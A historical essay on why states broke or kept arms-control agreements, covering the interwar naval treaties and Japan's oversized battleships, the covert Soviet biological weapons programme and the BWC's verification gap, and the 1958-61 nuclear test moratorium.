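The British saw signs of cheating. Their director of naval construction reportedly said of the figures for the *Mogami* that the Japanese must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was damaged by an explosion and docked for repairs at Gibraltar, where British engineers could see that she was too heavy. Little came of either case. Matthew Wright, a naval historian who writes for Navy General Board, explains that accusing a state of cheating meant accusing it of breaking international law, with consequences far beyond naval affairs. A government needed solid proof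 to do that and usually had none. It was easier to write an escape clause into the next treaty.

### Japan's silence in 1938

Britain, France and the United States signed that treaty in London in March 1936. It dropped the ratios and limited only the size of each ship, with capital ships held to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Under the text reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, each party had to send the others full details of a new ship at least four months before laying its keel. Historians often treat two of the treaty's provisions as a single "escalator clause". The first raised the gun limit to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers had not accepted 14 inches by April 1937. Japan declined that March. The second, Article 25, concerned tonnage and was not automatic. If an outside power authorised or built an oversized ship, any party could announce that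 it meant to exceed the limits, consult the others, and go over the limits after three months.

Japan was the obvious outside power. In December 1936 Grew (1936) reported that the attachés in Tokyo thought a 50,000-ton battleship possible. Such a ship might make existing battleships obsolete and give Japan "qualitative parity" with larger fleets. His British colleague told him in confidence that the Japanese were testing 18-inch guns. In January 1938 the American attaché, Captain Harold Bemis, reported two battleships under construction of "considerably greater tonnage than 35,000 tons", according to the site NavWeaps. The British, German and French attachés guessed 45,000 tons, while the Soviet attaché thought the ships would barely exceed 35,000.

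On 5 February 1938 the three treaty powers delivered notes in Tokyo. According to Hansard (1938), the official record of parliament, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons that there had been "persistent and cumulative reports" of oversized Japanese ships. The three powers would resume their freedom of action unless Japan gave explicit assurances by 20 February that the reports were unfounded.

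An official at Japan's Admiralty said that giving assurances would be a step back toward "the yoke of the ratio system", according to *Strong Cruisers*, a New Zealand newspaper report of the time in Papers Past. In a Papers Past report a few days later, another spokesman complained that if Japan disclosed its plans it would be binding itself to a treaty it had rejected, and if it kept quiet the other powers would use its silence as a pretext to expand. On 12 February Japan refused to disclose its plans. It also declined to consult on future limits.

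The Americans now had to decide what they could conclude from Japan's refusal to answer. On 8 March Cordell Hull (1938), the secretary of state, cabled London that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship over the limit, and that using Article 25 was therefore open to serious objection. President Franklin Roosevelt approved the telegram. Hull preferred Article 26, which covered any other change of circumstances that affected a party's security, and he thought the refusal was such a change. But Article 26 allowed a party to depart only from its building programme for the year, so Hull seems to have wanted to read it as covering tonnage as well.

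The British preferred Article 25, and Hull gave way within days on condition that the note be reworded. In his draft, he argued that Japan's refusal "leaves no alternative" but to accept the reports. The three governments thus treated a lack of information as grounds for action. They were right about Japan but far too cautious, because *Yamato* displaced over 60,000 tons by the treaty's measure and carried nine 18.1-inch guns. She weighed about 70,000 tons fully loaded, and Kure had to deepen a dry dock by several feet to build her, according to PBS's *Gigantic Hull*.

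Secrecy had worked quite well. Japanese officials never wrote down the true calibre of the guns and called them a "special type" of the ordinary 40 cm (16-inch) gun. In an August 1944 bulletin, the U.S. Office of Naval Intelligence still put the ship at 40,000 tons and doubted that it had the larger guns.

### How much larger?

The consultations began on 31 March 1938, and the powers disagreed about how large a ship to allow. France did not want to exceed 35,000 tons unless another European state did, and feared that having no limit would set off warship building on the Continent. At a meeting that the American ambassador, Joseph Kennedy, reported on 12 April, Admiral Lord Chatfield and his colleagues argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. Britain wanted a low limit because it was short of money and its home dockyards could not take a ship more than 110 feet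 wide. A 45,000-ton British design would have been wider than that.

In March the United States had wanted no upper limit. By May it would accept 45,000 tons but nothing lower, and Hull told Kennedy to offer the British either that limit or complete freedom for everyone. Hull added that the United States had agreed to a limit largely because of the British arguments. On 30 June the three powers signed a protocol that set the limit at 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch limit on guns. Britain signed a matching protocol with Germany the same day and announced that it would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the time being. Italy joined in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

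Fear of Japan's new ships probably determined when the tonnage limit rose, but American naval plans determined how far. All three governments had much the same reports, yet France wanted to stay at 35,000 tons, Britain at about 40,000, and the United States wanted 45,000 or more. They disagreed because they differed in what they wanted to build and could afford. The U.S. Navy had been considering faster battleships since late 1937, because it thought its latest 35,000-ton class too slow for fleet work, and its first sketches in early 1938 came to just over 49,000 tons. The reports about Japan gave it a legal way to build a ship it already wanted. Without them, Washington would have had to choose between staying at 35,000 tons and breaking the treaty, and its worry over the legal grounds suggests that it would not have broken the treaty lightly.

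### Why Japan left

Japan was planning a technical breakthrough of its own when it left the treaties, and there is little sign that it feared a rival's. Kikuo Fujimoto, the navy's head of design, had his staff estimate the largest battleship that could pass through the Panama Canal, since the United States would want its ships to fit. Their estimate was close to the later American *Iowa* class, with 16-inch guns, and they proposed to build bigger. Fujimoto expected the Americans to answer with 18-inch guns by about 1941, so he wanted mountings that could later take 20-inch guns, which would keep Japan ahead for a decade. Japan did fear American numbers and industry, and it meant the bigger ship to offset them. Its navy minister told the Diet that freedom to choose its own designs would bring an advantage that made "numerical equality" unnecessary.

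According to the agency's study, the idea of a ratio came out of press coverage of the Washington conference, and by the 1930s the Japanese public resented it as a statement of Western superiority. But the capital-ship ratio was the same in 1922, when Japan accepted it, and in 1930, when Japan accepted it again under protest, so the ratio cannot by itself explain why Japan stayed for twelve years and then left.

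Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and then left the League of Nations. The agency's study concludes that Japan's leaders thought, probably correctly, that naval limits would get in the way of an empire. By 1934, the officers who had defended the treaties had also lost to those who wanted a larger fleet. Tomosaburo Kato could overrule his admirals in 1922, and Hamaguchi barely could in 1930, but after Hamaguchi's death nobody in Tokyo would confront them. This change is hard to separate from Japan's imperial ambitions, since the officers who wanted a larger fleet mostly wanted it for expansion in Asia. By the mid-1930s governments had also discovered that spending on warships could revive an economy, which removed one of the main attractions of a naval treaty.

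Japan's 1934 decision to leave the Washington Treaty supports Colin Gray's view that political aims decide whether agreements last. Battleships were no quicker to build in 1934 than in 1922, and outsiders could observe them about as well, so changes in technology or monitoring cannot explain the decision. Coe and Vaynman's argument better explains the cheating on tonnage, which happened where monitoring was weakest.

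### Did compliance cost too much?

Britain has the best claim to have suffered for keeping its word. It had pressed for the 14-inch limit, largely to save money, and had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936. Japan would not say before that deadline whether it would accept the limit. The Admiralty hoped for 16-inch guns but could not wait, so it ordered three more 14-inch ships in addition to the two it was already building. The Americans, on a slightly later schedule, switched their new ships to 16 inches. Every navy that kept to the tonnage limit also had to fit guns, armour and speed into 35,000 tons, while Germany built ships of nearly 42,000.

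American officers complained most about the freeze on Pacific fortifications, which they said left the Philippines exposed. The agency's study disputes this, because the United States was slow to build the bases and ships it needed after the freeze ended in 1936. It also argues that the treaties were not what kept the American fleet small, because for most of the treaty years the United States did not build up to its limits. Without the treaties, Japan might have built much more, and the gap in the Pacific might have been wider, since the Diet had voted before 1922 for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers.

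The treaties may have done some harm by encouraging complacency. According to the study, the American public favored naval reduction so firmly that Washington had nothing to threaten Japan with in 1935. That claim is overstated, since Roosevelt had persuaded Congress in 1934 to approve more than a hundred ships over the following eight years. Admirals everywhere complained about the treaties. Chatfield called the 1930 treaty a capitulation to "political force majeure", and an American naval adviser said that his country always got "the short end of the horn". The study found no admiral who thought his own navy had benefited from another's mistake.

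The 1922 treaty stopped a building race among three countries that did not want to pay for one, and for about a decade navies shrank and budgets fell. Countries that cheated gained little tonnage by comparison. An extra six or seven thousand tons made *Bismarck* a better ship, but the thirteen unfinished capital ships that the United States gave up in 1922 would have come to several hundred thousand tons. The limits did not stop countries that had decided to leave, and Japan went on to build *Yamato*. But Japan had to give two years' notice first, and the United States used some of that time to build.

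## Why did the Soviet Union secretly break the ban on biological weapons?

The Biological Weapons Convention bans its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. It has no inspections, even though a germ weapons plant is much harder to identify from outside than a battleship, because it can look like a vaccine factory. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

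Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told a committee of the U.S. Congress that the draft by Britain, which proposed the treaty, also banned research on biological weapons and provided for on-site checks. Moscow opposed the proposal at first, but changed its position in 1971 and settled the final wording with Washington. The two governments dropped both provisions. Without a ban on research, scientists caught working on a dangerous germ could say that they were studying a defence.

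Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1972. Leitenberg dates the Soviet leadership's approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971, and Zilinskas places the decision somewhere between 1969 and 1971. Moscow signed the convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Legally, the breach began only in 1975, but by then the expansion was more than three years old. Unlike Japan, which left the naval treaties before it built its giant battleship, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning a programme it had already approved. It was therefore not a state that complied at first and later broke the agreement out of fear.

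Signing the ban carried little risk for the Soviet Union. There were no inspectors, so exposure was unlikely, and secrecy let Moscow appear to comply. The Soviet government had also falsely accused the United States of germ warfare since 1949, so it would probably have struggled to explain a refusal to sign.

### A programme in trouble

The Soviet programme began in 1928, when, as Leitenberg points out, no other country had one and neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy. It grew after the Second World War, partly because the Red Army had captured scientists from Japan's large biological weapons unit and partly because Americans published so much about germ warfare. Theodor Rosebury, who had run a laboratory in the American wartime programme, wrote about it in the late 1940s. Some of the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought his writings were the main reason for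 the Soviet build-up of the 1950s.

Soviet leaders had some reason to fear American germ weapons in those years. In 1946 two aides advised President Harry Truman that using atomic and biological weapons in a war against the Soviet Union would need careful consideration, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013). In August 1967 a secret Soviet decree reviewed the evidence of a large American chemical and biological programme and called for matching preparations. Historians know of the decree only because Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, found a reference to it in an archive index. The American programme was real in 1967, so Soviet leaders could have worried about it without being deceived.

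By then the Soviet programme was stagnating. Igor Domaradskij, who later worked in it, recalled that it was producing so little that the military command considered closing it. Zilinskas gives two reasons. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons unnecessary, and Soviet biology was weak. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had used doctored data to persuade Stalin to suppress genetics, which remained banned until 1964. As a result, many Soviet microbiologists of the early 1970s did not understand the new molecular biology.

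Officials in both Washington and Moscow doubted that biological weapons were worth having. That view prevailed in Washington, but in Moscow a chemist and a general persuaded the government to pursue the weapons.

### The chemist and the general

Yuri Ovchinnikov was in his mid-thirties, had many contacts in Western science, and was rising fast in the Communist Party. He became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970 and soon after one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Western biologists were then learning to move genes from one organism to another. In Zilinskas's reconstruction, Ovchinnikov feared that the Soviet Union would fall hopelessly behind and concluded that only a military purpose would bring in money quickly.

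Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in the programme who later defected, said that Ovchinnikov sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971. In it, Ovchinnikov argued that the new biology was vital to national defence and that the state should commit to it for the long term, as it had to nuclear weapons. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum and knew its contents from friends at the academy. Former weapons scientists also credit Ovchinnikov with saying that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas says the remark may be apocryphal. Several of the scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in germ weapons but wanted influence, as well as money to hand out to colleagues.

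The Soviet Union was under two kinds of race pressure. It lagged in genetics, and Ovchinnikov was right to worry about that. The second pressure was the claim that the Pentagon would probably turn the new biology into weapons, which was a way to get funding to catch up.

General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor and former health minister, ran the General Staff directorate in charge of germ warfare. Some officers wanted to close his programme, and he was worried about what the Americans might do with the new biology. Zilinskas thinks he probably used fear of the Americans to defend the programme. Smirnov could say that Nixon had closed the US programme for show and moved the work to universities and private companies. Sceptical generals would have found this hard to refute, since Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength.

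American publications may have helped him. In 1970 a U.S. Army journal ran a lead article speculating about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Soviet readers may have taken it for American policy, because in the Soviet Union an article like that would usually have signalled official approval. Zilinskas says Smirnov undoubtedly saw this article and another, in which two retired Soviet generals alleged that the United States had long been working on "genetic weapons". But the second article appeared in 1977, too late to influence a decision made by 1971. At most it reflects what Soviet officers had been telling one another for some time.

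The Politburo was unlikely to question any of this. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior adviser on Soviet strategy, told interviewers in the early 1990s that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, disliked thinking about war and trembled when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Brezhnev left such matters to the defence minister. Another Soviet analyst said politicians exercised essentially no oversight of weapons procurement. Zilinskas infers from this that the General Staff made the real decision. Elsewhere he says the Politburo decided, and Leitenberg says the Central Committee did. These accounts are compatible if the party approved what the military and the academy had prepared.

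A top-secret decree in 1971 set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology company but reported to a new directorate of the General Staff. A second decree, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Ovchinnikov thus got money for Soviet biology as well as for weapons.

### How much of this is documented?

The Russian government still keeps secret the papers from when Soviet leaders decided to break the ban. Historians rely mainly on the accounts of about a dozen former weapons scientists, none of whom had the clearance to know how the leadership made that decision. The Central Committee papers that researchers obtained in 2006 date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

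| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow approved a large expansion before signing the convention | Former insiders' accounts of the edicts, and the creation of Biopreparat | Strong, though the exact date is uncertain |
| Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership | Near-consensus among the scientists interviewed, and praise from his institute's later director | Strong |
| Ovchinnikov's memorandum made the case for germ weapons | Pasechnik's report of what colleagues told him | Second-hand |
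| Weapons scientists heard that the United States was still making germ weapons | All those interviewed recalled KGB briefings to that effect | Strong, but mostly for later years |
| The General Staff made the real decision | Testimony about how the Politburo handled other weapons | Inference |
| Smirnov won over doubters with false reports about America | His position, and the habits of military intelligence | Inference |
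| Brezhnev wanted the programme to placate critics of better relations with the West | A remark attributed to him in 1971 | Conjecture |

Most of the evidence that Soviet officials disbelieved Nixon dates from after the decision to expand the Soviet programme, which weakens it. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured the former American germ warfare laboratories, which the US government was turning over to cancer research, and complained that the visit had been superficial. By then Moscow had already approved the expansion and signed the convention. The KGB gave its briefings to people already working in the programme, some of whom thought them a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas believes that the heads of the intelligence services had the raw reports and must have known that the Americans had really stopped. Scientists and middle-ranking officers may have believed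 that the Americans were continuing, but it is much less clear that the people at the top did.

The Soviet leadership also had motives unrelated to American germ weapons. The General Staff thought the United States was ahead in missile technology, and Soviet and Chinese troops had fought along their border in 1969. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked the scientists whom the weapons were for, many said China. Leitenberg adds that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so the targets must have been in Europe or China. If the Soviet government had mainly wanted to answer an American germ arsenal, it would presumably have wanted to be able to strike America.

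The secrecy also suggests that the motive was not purely defensive, because a weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff hoped for a technological surprise, much as Japan had with its 18-inch guns. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union would "continue massive military programs" while borrowing Western money and technology, and would be ready to gain the upper hand by the mid-1980s.

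Fear of falling behind probably still made a difference. The Soviet military habitually copied American advances, and the old programme was small and possibly about to close when Ovchinnikov began lobbying. Without the argument that America would exploit the new genetics, the programme might have stayed small. Officials in Moscow could fear what America might do with the new science without believing that it was breaking the ban.

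### Did the FBI make things worse?

American officials gave Moscow an extra reason to distrust Nixon. From 1965 the FBI and the U.S. Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to pass on messages that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. According to Leitenberg, other agencies knew nothing about this. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

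Garthoff (2000) suspected that the deception had backfired, and asked in *Polyakov's Run* whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". Dmitri Polyakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans and passed on false reports. Lobster's *Cold War Stories* relays a similar charge about an army sergeant named Cassidy, who misled Soviet intelligence for years about American nerve gas.

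In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the American deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But in 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He had interviewed former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior weapons scientists. He also noted that the Central Committee papers never mention the American messages, and that Soviet intelligence never located the supposed secret programme.

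Leitenberg is probably right about the decision, though these grounds are not conclusive. Papers from 1986 onwards contain little about what officials believed in 1971, and interviews decades later depend on memory. The false messages also arrived between late 1969 and mid-1971, just when Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case, so the dates don't rule out an effect. But the decision's supporters already had inflated intelligence reports, two decades of Soviet propaganda about American germ warfare, and strong institutional reasons of their own. The messages may have strengthened existing opinion without changing the outcome, in which case both of Leitenberg's statements would be true. Sending them was still reckless, because governments sometimes act on false beliefs about a rival's weapons, as the United States did over Iraq.

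### Discovery and denial

The biological weapons programme that followed was the largest any country has run. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, put the total workforce at about 70,000, some 40,000 of them at Biopreparat, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Yet in 1990, nearly twenty years after Moscow approved the expansion, the weapons in the Soviet stockpile still contained only strains that had not been genetically modified.

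In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and drifted over part of the city and six villages, killing dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. It closed the production plant soon afterwards and moved the work to Kazakhstan. The outbreak gave Western governments their best reason to suspect a violation, but they had little other evidence. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged American intelligence on the programme to be meagre and often of dubious value in the 1970s, and only slightly better in the 1980s.

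Pasechnik, who directed one of the main research institutes, defected to Britain in late October 1989, and British and American officials questioned him. President George H. W. Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, at Malta that December and did not raise the subject, according to the National Security Archive. Within weeks Soviet officials were arguing over how much to tell the West about Sverdlovsk. In March 1990 the United States and Britain formally asked Moscow to end the programme, and between May 1990 and July 1991 their leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow about it up to fifteen times. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reports that internal papers published in 2010 record Soviet leaders' debates about the cover-up as they faced these protests.

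Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. The Politburo had been discussing it under the heading "Special Problems" since November 1986. One plan was to destroy the stockpile but keep the rest of the programme. Leitenberg partly excuses Gorbachev, because the military habitually lied to him and he was dealing with German reunification, food shortages and republics that wanted independence. By this time the programme seems to have had little to do with fear of American germ weapons. It had tens of thousands of employees and powerful defenders in the General Staff and the military-industrial commission.

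Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted in 1992, under American pressure, that the programme had existed, and in April he issued an edict to dismantle it. But he left the officers who had run it in their posts, and new defectors reported that work was continuing. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to let the other two visit its military biological sites. Negotiations over the visits began in 1993 and failed in 1996. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators for deliberately exhausting the talks, and Yeltsin for losing interest. In December 1998 Russian and American officers agreed in principle to exchange visits, but in 2014 the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has again denied that there was ever an offensive programme.

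American and European aid helped former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites switch to civilian work, and visitors who came with the grants could see what the laboratories were doing, which the Trilateral Statement had not made possible. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, funded partly by foreign governments and companies, had spent nearly $190 million by 1999, and 1,055 of the 17,800 scientists receiving its grants were biologists. The military laboratories remained outside these arrangements.

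The Soviet case fits Colin Gray's argument well. The programme existed long before there was any American breakthrough to fear, and it continued long after any false story about America could have been useful. But Coe and Vaynman's argument also explains part of it. Genetic engineering promised better weapons from laboratories that outsiders could not tell apart from civilian ones, and the convention provided no way to inspect them. An ambitious government that was unlikely to be caught had almost no reason to comply.

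### Why the United States did not start again

The United States did not restart its offensive programme when it came to suspect Soviet cheating, or when Pasechnik confirmed it. The best-documented reason is that American officials had concluded in 1969 that biological weapons "lacked military usefulness", and Soviet cheating did not change that judgment. The United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation, so germ weapons would have added little. American governments evidently thought the country could safely be behind in biological weapons, as opponents of a crash hydrogen bomb programme had once thought about the hydrogen bomb.

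Matching the Soviet programme would not have protected anyone either. A stock of germ weapons does not stop an enemy's germs, but vaccines, treatments and detectors may help, and the convention permits research on all of them. Most arms races are different, because a country with fewer missiles than its rival, for example, may need to build more.

The quality of the evidence probably mattered as well. Before 1989 the United States had the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and some thin intelligence, which was enough to accuse the Soviet Union but not to justify abandoning a treaty the United States had helped write. By the time it had better evidence, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and Bush wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on Germany and many other issues. These last points are inferences, and American officials may have had other reasons that are still classified.

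Keith Payne's complaint that Washington is reluctant to confront violators has some merit here. Bush did not raise the programme at Malta, and repeated appeals to Gorbachev did not end it. But Washington could have pushed harder for the truth through diplomacy, without making any weapons, and when it pushed Yeltsin in 1992, he admitted the programme existed.

### Attempts to add verification

Members of the convention spent years in the 1990s negotiating a protocol to add verification. The United States refused to support it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. This was the transparency–security trade-off again, although the United States said it had nothing to hide. Most later efforts have stalled. According to Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, some specialists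 increasingly think that true verification may be impossible because permitted and forbidden work look so alike.

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's seven topics include compliance and verification, as CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) explains. The United States and six other countries gave the group a paper on compliance that was more concrete than anything else in over two decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. Some members want a legally binding verification treaty like the one that failed in 2001, while others prefer to agree on whatever practical improvements they can.

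On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI ...". Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel thought diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening and not worry too much about its technical content, since no expert expected AI alone to close the verification gap. He suggested more modest uses, such as searching public information for signs of a hidden programme. He noted that Washington had taken no further action by early December.

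The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes what happened next. The passage on biological weapons had taken less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan to go with it. Instead of submitting a working paper to the December 2025 meetings in Geneva, the United States held a lunchtime event on 15 December. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised it as a discussion of how AI could help with implementation, verification and enforcement. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed possible uses for AI, including helping governments fill in their voluntary annual reports, flagging worrying research and monitoring supply chains. He mentioned verification as a goal only at the end, without connecting it to AI. The other American speakers hardly mentioned verification, and the panel sidestepped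 a question about how to test whether such a system worked.

The working group did not finish its report that December, and Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which lasted a single day. The members gave the working group three more one-week sessions in 2026. One idea in its draft report was to create another group to develop compliance and verification measures, possibly including binding ones.

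Delegates discussed the compliance and verification paragraphs in February 2026 (CBW Events, *The BWC Working Group*, 2026). In the run-up to the August session, Iran had submitted the only working paper, which was about attacks on medical and biological facilities (CBW Events, 2026). That session ended on 21 August with a brief procedural report and a draft still under revision (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) described measurable progress on a proposed body to review new science, and deep disagreement over controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology. It did not mention an American verification system.

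António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned on 7 December 2026 that AI and other advances were making the destructive side of biology easier to obtain and faster to use. If he is right, Coe and Vaynman's model implies that the convention will need better detection of violations, and it still provides almost none. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, argues that perceptions may drive the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons more than capability does. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov's campaign is an example of how perceptions could do so.

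Guterres was speaking at the opening of the working group's final session. Members were still discussing a "path towards strengthening compliance and verification", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, and had a week to agree on a report for the convention's 2027 review conference. More than a year after Trump's speech, the American proposal had led to a side event and a list of possible uses for AI, but no verification system.

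## Why did one halt to nuclear testing collapse and later limits last?

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the nuclear test halt that began in late 1958 had no common text. It consisted of separate statements by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and there were no inspectors. It lasted just under three years, until the Soviet Union set off more than fifty nuclear explosions in a little over two months. A narrower treaty signed in 1963 is still in force, and since 1998 no state except North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon.

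### An informal halt

On 31 March 1958 Moscow announced that it would stop testing if the Americans and the British did the same. The halt took hold only after seven months and many hurried tests, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American defence research organisation CNA. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for a year from the start of treaty talks in Geneva, unless the Soviets resumed theirs. The talks opened on 31 October, but Soviet testing continued into November. On 7 November Eisenhower complained about this in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) but kept the American halt in place.

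American officials disagreed about whether a halt was in the country's interest. Records published by the National Security Archive show that Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials thought the United States needed tests to stay ahead of the Soviets. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought a halt would improve the country's image. In March 1958 a White House panel, the Ad Hoc Working Group (1958), reported on whether a halt could be verified. It attached a study by the physicists Harold Brown and Hans Bethe of how to hide underground tests, and a CIA estimate of how a halt that September would affect Soviet weapons.

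Hiding a test was easier than the negotiators had assumed. In the summer of 1958 Western and Soviet experts proposed a network of about 180 monitoring posts. American underground tests that autumn produced weaker seismic signals than the experts had expected. In 1959 American physicists worked out that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling, would shake the ground far less. Washington then wanted more inspections than Moscow would accept, so the treaty talks stalled and the halt continued without a treaty.

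Eisenhower had extended his pledge to the end of 1959, and pressure to resume testing grew as that date approached. Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, said on television that the country could not "afford to fall behind", TIME reported. Christian Herter, Dulles's successor, wanted to continue the halt week by week while publicly reserving the right to test, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting*. Vice President Richard Nixon said at the same meeting that some people wanted to begin underground testing at once and others thought the country should never test again.

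On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but would give notice first. It would continue weapons research in the laboratory. The next day an official, Bankhardt (1959), was drafting a reply to inquiries about how ready the country was to test again. The Soviet government had promised that August not to resume testing unless the Western powers did.

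France had not promised to stop testing. It exploded its first bomb, of about 70 kilotons, in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, and carried out three more above-ground tests by April 1961. Because France was an American ally, the Soviet Union could say that the West was still testing.

The United States also came close to breaking its own pledge. During the halt, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory carried out about 35 "hydronuclear" experiments, in which a bomb core barely reaches a chain reaction and the nuclear energy released is less than the energy from a pound of TNT. Eisenhower approved them in secret, mainly so that designers could check that weapons would not go off by accident, and his officials did not count them as tests.

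### Why did Khrushchev resume?

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, met President John F. Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961 and threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would have endangered Western access to Berlin. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall on 13 August. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume nuclear testing and conducted its first test on 1 September.

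The declassified records are mostly American, and they are better evidence of Washington's thinking than of Khrushchev's actions. For the Soviet side, historians rely heavily on participants' accounts, above all those of Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In his memoirs, Sakharov recalled that Khrushchev summoned the weapon scientists on 10 July 1961 and told them that tests would resume in the autumn. Khrushchev's stated reasons were that the international situation had worsened and that the Soviet Union had tested less than the United States.

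The Soviet Union had indeed tested less. By the end of 1958 the Americans had exploded nearly 200 devices and the Soviets fewer than 90. But this was a general lag, and there is little sign that Khrushchev feared a particular American breakthrough. The Soviet announcement did complain about American work on a neutron bomb, which would kill more by radiation than by blast. It also claimed that Washington was looking for a pretext to test. Some American officials did want to resume, and Eisenhower had said publicly that the country was free to. But Kennedy had not agreed, and in the summer of 1961 a panel of scientists told him there was no technical urgency.

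Khrushchev also does not seem to have given way to his weapon designers. Some of them were eager to test designs that had built up over three years, but Sakharov remembered Khrushchev using the July meeting to announce a decision rather than to consult them. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would mainly help the Americans. Khrushchev publicly scolded him at length over dinner and told him to leave politics to the politicians.

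*Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, a summary of the news of 9 September 1961, reports Khrushchev's insistence that he had resumed testing "with an aching heart", and only because the West was threatening war over the proposed German treaty. This explanation was self-serving, but the dates fit. His wish for political effect is clearest in the largest test, which he announced in advance. On 30 October, a Soviet bomber dropped a 50-megaton bomb over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. The bomb had almost no military use because it weighed about 27 tonnes, too much for any missile of the time, and the bomber needed special modification to carry it. Most of the other explosions were ordinary weapons development. Berlin probably explains the timing, and the lag in testing explains why Khrushchev wanted a long series rather than a single large explosion.

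Some of the political effects were unwelcome in Moscow. TIME described protests in Tokyo, Denmark and London, where Bertrand Russell's anti-nuclear campaigners sat down near the Soviet embassy. It also described anger in African countries that had counted on Soviet support against the French tests.

### How quickly could Washington answer?

The Soviets hid their preparations for at least the seven weeks between Khrushchev's July meeting and the first explosion. They probably hid them for several months, because a series of more than fifty tests requires bombs, instruments and crews at more than one site. Soviet diplomats kept negotiating in Geneva throughout.

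Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place in Nevada ten days later. Atmospheric tests took much longer to start. *October 1961*, a list of declassified papers from the Office of the Historian, records that the Pentagon sent Kennedy a proposed schedule on 9 October and that Glenn Seaborg, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed another uncontrolled moratorium. Kennedy hesitated, partly because of fallout, and American atmospheric tests did not begin until 25 April 1962. For nearly eight months, therefore, the Soviet Union could learn from large atmospheric explosions while the United States could not.

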